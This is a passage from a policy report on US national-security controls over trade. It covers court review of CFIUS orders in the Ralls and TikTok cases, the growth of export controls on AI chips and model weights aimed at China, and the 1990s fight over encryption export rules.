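- **The bar on review.** Courts assume that Congress has left constitutional claims open unless there is "clear and convincing" evidence that it meant to close them, and the judges found none. Ralls was not asking them to assess the threat. It was asking whether it had a right to see and answer the evidence before the President decided.
- **The property.** Ralls gained full property rights under Oregon law when the purchase closed. The government could not weaken those rights by warning in advance that it might take them away. Ralls also had not given them up by filing late, because the rules allowed companies to file after closing.
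- **The procedure.** The court relied on earlier cases about groups that the State Department designates as foreign terrorist organisations. Even those groups have a right to notice, to the unclassified evidence and to a chance to rebut it. The court held that Ralls had the same rights. Its meetings with officials were not enough, because it could not respond to concerns that nobody had explained.

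The government could still withhold classified evidence, and the President did not have to explain his reasoning. The court did not overturn Obama's finding and said it did not know whether a fairer procedure would have changed his decision.

The case then returned to the district court, which ordered CFIUS to give Ralls the unclassified material, consider its response and make a new recommendation. Obama's order stayed in force in the meantime. The judge also refused to let Ralls sell the companies, worth about $6 million, for $50,000, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, a note by the law firm Wiley Rein.

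The two sides settled in late 2015 and did not publish the terms. fDi Intelligence reported that Ralls still had to sell but could choose the buyer, and Ralls chose an Atlanta doctor.

The law firm Steptoe suggests in *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* that the government had more at stake than the wind farms. Ralls had also disputed the committee's power to issue orders without the President, and the appeals court had revived that claim. If CFIUS can impose conditions by order, companies have much less room to bargain over a mitigation agreement. The settlement avoided a ruling on whether CFIUS had this power, and in 2018 Congress gave it express authority to suspend a deal during its review.

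Ralls won a right that few other companies can be sure of having. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) pointed out that most companies file before they close a deal, when their property rights still depend on conditions such as government approval. McCusker calls this a catch-22, because a company that waits for approval may have no property to defend in court, while one that buys first risks having to sell at a loss. McCusker also warns that officials could respond to the ruling by classifying more of their evidence.

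CFIUS sometimes explains its concerns before a deal closes. In 2024, for example, it set them out in a letter to Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel, and the companies replied at length.

### The 2020 orders against TikTok

Courts stopped part of Trump's action against TikTok, but that part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) rather than the CFIUS statute. IEEPA lets a President restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Trump invoked it on 6 August 2020 and told the Commerce Secretary to list the dealings with ByteDance that would become illegal. Eight days later he used the CFIUS statute to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations. He based that order on ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a Shanghai company whose app was popular with American teenagers. ByteDance had not filed the purchase with CFIUS and later merged the app into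 TikTok.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recorded the government's two reasons for acting. The government said China could use data on TikTok's 100 million American users for blackmail and espionage, and could use the app to spread propaganda and censor its critics. The first reason resembled the concern about Grindr, but the second went further because it made the content Americans watched a security matter.

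The Commerce Department's list barred app stores from offering TikTok starting 27 September. From 12 November, it would also have barred other companies from hosting the app or carrying its traffic.

IEEPA, however, does not let a President restrict the import or export of "informational materials", either "directly or indirectly". Congress added this exemption in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from countries under embargo. In 1994 it extended the exemption to every format and medium.

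The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings between companies. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington rejected that argument hours before the app-store ban was due to start. He wrote that the purpose and effect of the rules were to reduce the number of American users "to zero", according to Treasury & Risk's *In 11th Hour, Why a DC Judge Sided With TikTok Against Trump* (2020).

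Three TikTok creators won a broader injunction in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The judge relied on the word "indirectly", reasoning that a rule that does not mention videos still regulates them if it stops 100 million people from sharing them. In December Nichols also blocked the whole list. He faulted the Commerce Department for not considering other ways to reduce the risk, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*.

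The judges could review the list because a government department had issued it and IEEPA has no clause that forbids review. The President issued the order to sell TikTok under a statute that does have such a clause, and the injunctions did not affect that order. CFIUS extended the deadline for the sale twice, to 4 December, and then did not enforce it. ByteDance challenged this order too, but the appeals court put the case on hold in 2021.

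### The 2024 act and the joint venture

President Biden withdrew the emergency-powers order in 2021 but kept the order to sell. CFIUS and ByteDance negotiated over a plan that would let ByteDance keep TikTok if an American company guarded the data. The committee eventually stopped engaging and gave no substantive explanation, according to McCusker.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named ByteDance and TikTok and required app stores and hosting companies to drop the app unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. The law covered much of what the Commerce Department had tried to ban, but it did not depend on IEEPA. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials therefore did not apply, and TikTok had to rely on the First Amendment.

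The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. It assumed that the law burdened speech, but held that protecting Americans' data from China justified that burden, without relying on the propaganda argument. The justices based their decision on the public evidence and did not use the classified material the government had filed.

TikTok went offline for a few hours that weekend. Trump returned to office on 20 January and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single 90-day extension, and only if the President certified progress towards a sale. Trump delayed enforcement four more times, so TikTok kept operating for a year after the deadline.

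In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American app. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the venture would legally count as foreign-controlled, and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture. Some members of Congress asked whether the license was legal, because the law forbids ByteDance and the venture from cooperating on the algorithm after a sale. But the law lets the President decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had already approved the plan.

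In 2020 the courts restricted the government's use of a security power, IEEPA, but they were enforcing an exemption that Congress had written. Congress then bypassed that exemption for TikTok and similar apps, while leaving it in place for other uses of IEEPA. The exemption worked as a check because the government could not ban TikTok until legislators had publicly voted for a ban. No comparable check applied to Trump's refusal to enforce the ban. Because he could have ended the delay at any time, he had a strong position in deciding who would own TikTok.

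### Could courts do more?

McCusker argues that judicial review of CFIUS remains too weak. Companies that abandon a deal under pressure never receive a presidential order they could challenge. If they challenge the committee itself, a later decision by the President can make the lawsuit pointless. McCusker also writes that nobody has sued since the 2018 act, but ByteDance and the two steel companies did. Neither case produced a ruling on the merits, however, so the broader complaint holds.

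McCusker suggests that Chinese investors claim discrimination by national origin. Ralls lost on this point in the district court and did not appeal that ruling, but McCusker thinks a foreign corporation would have a better case. Such a claim might get past the bar on judicial review because the appeals court's reasoning left room for constitutional claims.

The claim would still be hard to win. McCusker relies on the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. A claim against the federal government has to rest on the Fifth, and courts give it much more freedom than the states to treat foreigners differently. Assessing a buyer's links to a foreign government is also part of CFIUS's job. The other foreign-owned turbines in Oregon could suggest unequal treatment, but the government could answer that their owners came from friendlier countries.

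McCusker also draws on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. McCusker expects the decision to help companies argue that CFIUS acts arbitrarily and must give reasons. That seems too hopeful, because the decision concerned what statutes mean, not how well agencies explain themselves. It would be more useful in a dispute over jurisdiction, such as whether Magnachip was an American business, but it would not open the President's own decisions to review by courts.

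The usual reply is that judges cannot assess a secret threat. The D.C. Circuit accepted this in the Ralls case, saying that to review Obama's findings it would have to exercise "judgment in the realm of foreign policy and national security". The argument is convincing for what Sany might do beside a bombing range, but less so for whether a deal counts as foreign investment or whether a condition addresses a risk that the purchase created. Judges can often answer those questions from the statute and the terms of the deal. In the 2020 TikTok cases, judges ruled on the limits of IEEPA without deciding how dangerous the app was.

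Eichensehr and Hwang see early signs that judges may defer less as security claims widen, though perhaps only when the government's concern is mainly economic. The U.S. Steel case would have been a good test, but Trump approved the purchase before the court ruled.

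## How did export controls come to cover chips, software and people?

The United States has controlled exports in peacetime since 1949, at first to keep scarce goods at home and strategic goods away from the Soviet bloc. The controls now also cover foreign-made chips, source code and some work Americans do for foreign customers. Officials made most of these extensions by regulation, without new legislation.

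### From shortages to the Cold War

In 1940 Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment, and two years later it added civilian goods. Congress kept the power after the war because foreign demand for American goods threatened to push up prices at home, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey recount in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Demand was high because the war had destroyed so much industry and farming in Europe and East Asia.

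The Export Control Act of 1949 listed three purposes: protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy and guarding national security. Export controls therefore had an economic aim from the start, but that aim was to prevent shortages and inflation. Staying ahead of a competitor and earning money for the government became aims much later.

Also in 1949, the United States and its main European allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate what they withheld from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. American controls went further than the list the allies agreed on, and by the late 1960s American companies were complaining that they lost sales to European and Japanese competitors.

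Congress then began to loosen the system. A 1969 act required the government to justify to Congress any security restriction on goods that buyers could get from other countries, and to tell exporters why it had refused them a licence. In 1977 Congress decided that whether a country faced controls should no longer depend only on whether its government was Communist. The Export Administration Act of 1979 relaxed the controls further, and today's regulations, the EAR, are based on it.

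### Controls without a statute

Congress gave these statutes expiry dates and often failed to renew them in time. When the 1969 act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. Later presidents used its successor, IEEPA, the emergency-powers law that Trump invoked against TikTok. Presidents kept the whole system in force under emergency powers from 1994 to 2018, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes the 1979 act as "defunct" for most of the two decades before 2018.

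The expiry date did little to make legislators reconsider the controls, because the President could continue them by declaring an emergency and renewing the declaration each year.

After the Cold War, the first Bush administration also shifted the focus of the controls to the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Members of its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agree on lists of sensitive goods but cannot block one another's sales. The United States therefore lost one way to stop allies from selling goods that the United States itself would not sell.

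### The 2018 act

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave the system a permanent statute, ending its reliance on emergency powers. But it dropped the 1979 act's requirement that the government renew foreign-policy controls every year and explain them to Congress.

ECRA was the first export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as part of national security. It requires the Commerce Department to refuse a licence if the export would significantly harm the American defence industry. That harm can include job losses among workers whose skills are needed to make things the government buys for national security. The act dropped the earlier power to restrict exports because of shortages, but a few of these restrictions remain in the regulations, including one on exporting horses by sea.

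Congress also told the executive branch to find and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on 14 broad categories, among them artificial intelligence, robotics and brain-computer interfaces. Companies urged it to be selective, and it mostly was. For example, it controlled software specially designed to automate the analysis of satellite and other geospatial images, rather than AI as a whole. Some members of Congress complained about its slow pace.

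Nearly all American exports are subject to the EAR in some way, but Fergusson and colleagues report that only 0.4% by value, or $6.3 billion, required a licence in 2019. BIS refused about 1% of the roughly 33,000 applications for physical goods that year. The refusal rate understates the effect of the controls, since exporters who expect a refusal may not apply.

### Reaching people, buyers and foreign factories

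The simplest export control is a list of sensitive goods. Officials have added several others, which depend on who receives an item, what they will do with it or how it was made.

An export can take place entirely inside the United States. Suppose an engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague the controlled design notes for a chipmaking machine. The law treats this as an export to China, so the employer needs a licence if mailing the notes to China would require one. This is called a *deemed export*, and it can involve technical knowledge or source code. The colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country's rules apply. In 2019, about 4% of licence applications were for deemed exports, and about 44% of those deemed export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

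*End-use controls* can apply to products that are on no list. A company can normally ship an ordinary industrial pump to a foreign dairy without a licence, but it needs one if it knows a buyer will use the pump to make nerve gas. Some end-use controls apply to services that Americans provide, and ECRA extended these to cover services for foreign military intelligence. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official whom Fergusson and colleagues quote, gave the example of an American who helps a Chinese military intelligence agency operate a commercial satellite. The controls could prohibit that help even if the American transferred no controlled goods, software or technology.

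The *Entity List* names foreign companies, agencies and people. Sellers need a licence to supply most of them with anything subject to the EAR. A listed police bureau, for example, might be unable to buy an American-made office printer without a licence, even if the school next door could. BIS first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who diverted goods to weapons programmes. It later broadened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, and by 2020 the list had 1,644 entries.

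BIS added some of those entries for human rights reasons. In October 2019, for instance, it listed police bureaus in Xinjiang, China, and makers of surveillance cameras and facial recognition software over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. There was some precedent for this, since the 1979 act already required licences for police equipment and ECRA names the protection of human rights as a goal of foreign policy, but these entries put a list about weapons programmes to a very different use.

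The *foreign direct product rule* covers some goods made abroad with American technology. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American software or machines, the rule can require a licence to sell it to a buyer in China, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The rule dates from the Cold War, but its uses were fairly narrow until 2020.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an *is-informed letter*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes one provision that lets BIS do this when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. In August 2022, for example, the government told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The public learned of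 this because Nvidia told its investors. The Commerce Department used the same kind of letter in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models.

### Huawei

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. The official reason was that Huawei had broken American sanctions on Iran, but the listing was also part of a campaign to keep the company's equipment out of 5G networks around the world. BIS would refuse licences by default, though it made temporary exceptions so that existing networks and phones could keep working.

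The listing also became part of trade negotiations. After meeting President Xi in June 2019, Trump said that American companies could keep selling to Huawei if the sales posed no great security problem.

Huawei could still get its most important chips, which its own engineers designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured. The Entity List did not cover these chips because they were made abroad and contained few American parts. But TSMC's factories relied on American machines and software. In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with these tools.

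Huawei could still have bought ready-made chips that another company had designed. In August BIS extended its controls to any chip made with the specified American technology, whoever designed it, if Huawei was involved in the purchase. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei the next month. Later that year the American chip company Qualcomm got a licence to sell Huawei chips for 4G phones, but not for the newer 5G ones. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand, and the company's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

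Each step was defensible, because the previous rule had left an obvious way around it. But together they turned a measure against one company for breaking sanctions into a restriction on chip factories around the world. They also showed how much foreign production the United States could control through American machines and software. In 2022 it used versions of the same rule against all of Russia and against China's advanced chip industry.

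### The October 2022 chip rules

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole, whether or not a buyer was on a list. They required a licence to send chips to China if the chips exceeded certain levels of processing power and connection speed, and to supply Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip factories. New versions of the foreign direct product rule covered chips made abroad. Americans also needed a licence to help those factories, even if they supplied no American goods. American toolmakers quickly withdrew staff from Chinese plants.

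BIS said that China could use the technology for advanced weapons, military decisions and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had once tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

One argument for this aim is that military and civilian uses of computing are hard to separate in China, where the government has a policy of turning commercial technology to military use. A chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train a system that picks targets. On this view, a control on military users alone would fail because the army could get the chips from a civilian company. The drawback is that most of the computing the controls affect is probably commercial. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule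 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as limiting Chinese companies' ability to build the most advanced AI for both "military and civilian purposes".

The precision of the 2022 thresholds helped companies comply with the rules but also made it possible to design around them. Nvidia made a version of its A100 chip for China, the A800, with a connection speed just below the limit. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips that scored 4,800 or more, such as Nvidia's H100 at nearly 16,000, needed a licence. Some smaller chips also needed one if their performance was high enough for their size.

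Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores less than 2,400 but has fast memory that makes it good at running AI models. In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia another letter requiring a licence for the H20 as well. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In two and a half years the controls had spread to much weaker chips, although the stated danger was largely the same.

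### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published a rule that would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The United States and 18 close partners would have faced few limits on buying them. Most other countries would have been capped at roughly 50,000 of the best chips each through 2027, with several ways to get more. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would generally have got none. The rule covered many countries not considered hostile, partly to stop smuggling through them and partly to influence where companies built large AI data centres.

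It also added model weights to the control list for the first time. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer's permission. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights for anyone to download. Mayer Brown points out that the control applied to the weights, not to the model as such. Letting a foreign customer send questions to a model on an American server would not have given the customer the weights.

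The fear of theft was reasonable, because a stolen copy of a model's weights cannot be recalled. But the training threshold could go out of date as quickly as the thresholds for outbound investment. The exemption for published weights also let a developer escape the control by publishing dangerous weights, although there is little point in restricting the export of something already online.

The rule never took practical effect. Chip companies and foreign governments protested. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure which parts still applied, because the rule had also added earlier guidance to the regulations.

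BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including the entry for model weights, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. US controls on foreign-made chips therefore extend further than they did before, even though the repealed rule's planned licence requirements for most countries are gone.

### A share of the sales

In July 2025, during talks with China over trade and rare-earth minerals, the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences for the H20 after all. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips they sold in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score, if the government got 25%.

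Neither payment made the chips less useful to the Chinese military. A 15% charge could not make the H20 safe to sell in August if it had been too dangerous in April, and if the chip was safe, the security law gave the government no reason to charge for permission. Officials also argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give them less reason to buy from Huawei. That is a serious argument, but it supports selling the chips with or without a payment.

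The legal basis was also weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids fees for considering licence applications. The companies needed licences from the government that was asking for the money, which weakens any argument that they volunteered to pay.

In January 2026 the administration found another way to collect the 25%. A new BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level, and required the chips to be tested in the United States before they went to China. Most of them are made in Taiwan, so they would enter the United States for testing as imports, and Trump put a 25% tariff on them. The tariff is formally not a tax on exports, although the money still comes from sales to China.

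The administration probably did not first agree to the sales for the revenue, since the 15% came after the July decision. But earning money from licences gives the government a reason to approve them that is unrelated to security, and outsiders cannot tell how much that reason influenced an approval.

### Chip sales to China in late 2026

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to publish licence records for Nvidia and AMD, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,868. The approvals came within six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's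 *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

They included 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for the online retailer Alibaba. Both are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The department added some buyers to the list only after their purchases had been approved.

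Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals for the H200 (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) account of that report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was also restricting purchases. It let in the first H200 deliveries in August under its own case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter.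 By 18 November the company had stopped shipping these chips and left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

While it was approving direct sales, the government tightened control over the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. It exempts systems that only recommend products or videos. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, but largely exempts American-owned companies there.

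BIS had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. The rule therefore controls the chips instead of the rental. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, because the regulations treat the change of use as a transfer. This applies even if the owner has never dealt with an American supplier.

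Licensing so many chips for China while restricting access to similar chips in Malaysia is hard to explain as a single security policy. One possible explanation is that officials can attach conditions to a licensed sale but may know little about a rental abroad. Divisions within the government may explain it better. In an unusual statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed its release. The Treasury and Commerce departments had also disagreed over whether to restrict Megaspeed.

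### The affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would automatically extend the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Before then, a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The rule would close that gap, but it would also cover thousands of companies that no official had examined and require exporters to trace their customers' owners.

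China objected and announced sweeping controls on rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers need. After Trump and Xi reached a truce, each government suspended its new measures for a year from November 2025. On 9 November 2026, the day the American suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to 10 January 2027. The same day, China said it would suspend its own controls on 16 American organisations for two more months to carry out an agreement reached in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

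The affiliates rule has been a bargaining tool for nearly all its existence, and the length of its suspension has followed the negotiations with China. Giving up one security measure to protect the supply of rare earths can still be a security decision, because rare earths are also used in weapons. The rule will take effect in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

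## What has limited export controls?

In 2000 the US government gave up most of its export controls on encryption, after a decade in which foreign companies sold strong encryption products, American companies lobbied against the controls, and a mathematician successfully challenged them in court. Such reversals are unusual. Export law contains several formal limits, but officials can set most of them aside, and courts can seldom review their decisions.

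### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, almost all users of encryption were military, so the US government classed every encryption product as a munition, whatever its purpose, as Diffie and Landau recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). The State Department licensed munitions, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Each licence covered a named product and customer and could take weeks or months to get. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

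Export controls on encryption became a problem once banks and ordinary companies needed it for their computer networks. Officials tried to separate military from civilian products by the strength of their encryption, but a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

Although the controls applied only to exports, they also weakened the encryption Americans used. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market cost extra and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was weaker, so companies tended to sell weak encryption everywhere. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. The government never seriously asked Congress to restrict encryption inside the United States.

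In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA Data Security to speed up approval of products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times as hard to guess as a 40-bit one. A personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month.

### The 1996 move to Commerce

In November 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's list to Commerce's, which generally has milder rules. But the licensing staff moved with it, and encryption did not get the usual protections. The Bureau of Export Administration's (later BIS) *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) controlled encryption software even if it was already public. A professor could mail a book of encryption code abroad but needed a licence to send the same code on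 a floppy disk.

Export controls had already produced an inconsistent result with PGP, an email encryption program. A grand jury investigated its author, Philip Zimmermann, for more than a year before the case was dropped. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it.

Under the 1996 rule, the government also used export permission to influence what companies built. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop or sell "key recovery" systems, which would let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge. They had to show progress every six months to renew the permission. A control meant to protect foreign intelligence gathering also became a tool of domestic policing, as the Justice Department joined the review of licences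 and officials increasingly justified the policy by pointing to terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle partly to make a political point. Export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. Snuffle showed how to build encryption using a hash function. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a licence to export the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper about it. He sued in February 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper.

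In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein. The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. A computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code. In the majority's view, code was still protected as speech even though it also did something useful.

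The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Courts rarely accept such rules, and this one had few safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a limit the judges called "little better than no constraint at all". The 90-day deadline for a decision no longer applied if officials referred the case to the President. An applicant who lost could not go to court.

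The majority stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, and they gave no opinion on object code. The government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate danger, which might have justified a restraint. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who export encryption code want to use it, not discuss it, and that Bernstein could challenge how the rules applied to his own work but not the rules as a whole.

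The victory lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the hearing. Bernstein challenged the new rules too and lost in 2003 because a judge found that he lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

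Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it. Because the rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without weighing the two. The ruling still stands, but neither case produced a binding appeals decision that the export rules were unconstitutional.

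### Foreign products and industry pressure

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in May 1999, up from 656 at the end of 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit American standard. An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey, and the number of products is weak evidence of their sales. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be weaker than labeled. But customers couldn't check the labels, so some bought the foreign products anyway.

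The German company Brokat shows what American companies feared. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, according to a federal advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the controls were costing American companies sales of other software too.

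According to Schneier's *International Cryptography* (1999), the US government first said that no foreign encryption products existed and then, when surveys found hundreds, said that they were no good. As late as 2001, the Department of Commerce maintained that export controls could be "very effective" because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, judged that it had worked for forty of its fifty years.

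In 1996, a National Research Council panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommended looser controls. Officials could not easily dismiss the panel as uninformed, because 13 of its 16 experts had security clearances. In 1998, the administration let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

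In 1999 a bill to lift export controls on most encryption passed five House committees and was heading for a vote. Vice President Al Gore was running for President and wanted Silicon Valley's support. On 16 September he announced that the administration would make similar changes itself, which let the administration keep the power to write the rules.

### Did the courts or the market end the controls?

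The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country. Most products needed a technical review, but a company could ship after 30 days unless officials objected. Companies could also sell mass-market products to foreign governments, but they needed a licence to sell governments other encryption products. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after sending officials a copy or its web address. When the European Union dropped its controls among members and close partners that June, the United States relaxed its rules further.

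Commercial pressure probably did more than the courts to limit export controls on encryption. Bernstein's case concerned source code, and the Ninth Circuit had not protected finished commercial products, which mattered far more to industry. The new rules freed those products as well. The government had been loosening the controls in steps since 1992, and each step followed commercial pressure at least as closely as it followed the litigation.

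The courts' influence is clearest in the treatment of open-source code, where a notice replaced the licence that the Ninth Circuit had objected to. Even there, the government cited the growth of open-source development as a reason for the change. A law-journal note, *First Amendment Freedoms*, gives the Bernstein ruling more credit, arguing that it helped opponents of controls win. The lawsuit did give officials a reason to compromise, since the Supreme Court might have struck down controls on source code altogether. They avoided that risk by changing the rules first, which left the constitutional question open.

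The change lasted. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he gave up within weeks.

### Published information and fundamental research

The export rules generally exclude information and software that are already public. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A university laboratory can let a Chinese doctoral student help develop a new chip design without a deemed export licence, as long as the laboratory is free to publish the work. If a corporate sponsor can veto publication, the exclusion does not apply.

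These exclusions protect academics well but do little for a company that keeps its technology secret. They are also set by regulation, so officials can narrow them without a vote in Congress, as they did for encryption software in 1996. ECRA itself carries over the exemption for informational materials that stopped the TikTok ban in 2020, though the exemption does not apply to some security controls.

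The other protection is the First Amendment. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that it probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not the model's weights. The legal status of weights is less settled than they suggest, because their argument relies partly on the claim that the Ninth Circuit denied that object code is speech, when the court left that question open. Their conclusion may still be right, because people cannot read weights the way programmers read source code.

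### Foreign availability

Refusing to sell a product achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere. ECRA therefore requires officials to have a process for checking whether a foreign product is comparable in quality and plentiful enough to make an American control ineffective. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), also calls for "a mechanism to address that disparity". It does not require officials to lift the control, so they could, for example, press the other country to adopt a matching one.

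The 1979 act had a similar test, but Clinton exempted encryption from it in 1996. He said that exports could do harm even if comparable products were available abroad, and that disclosing the facts about foreign products to the public or a judge would expose secrets. The secrecy argument had some merit, because the NSA may have known which foreign products it could break, and publishing that would have told its targets what to avoid. But the exemption removed the test for encryption, where foreign supply was one of the strongest arguments against control.

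### Public comment on emerging technologies

Section 4817 of ECRA sets out a more careful procedure for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies. Several departments must jointly consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The public must also get a chance to comment.

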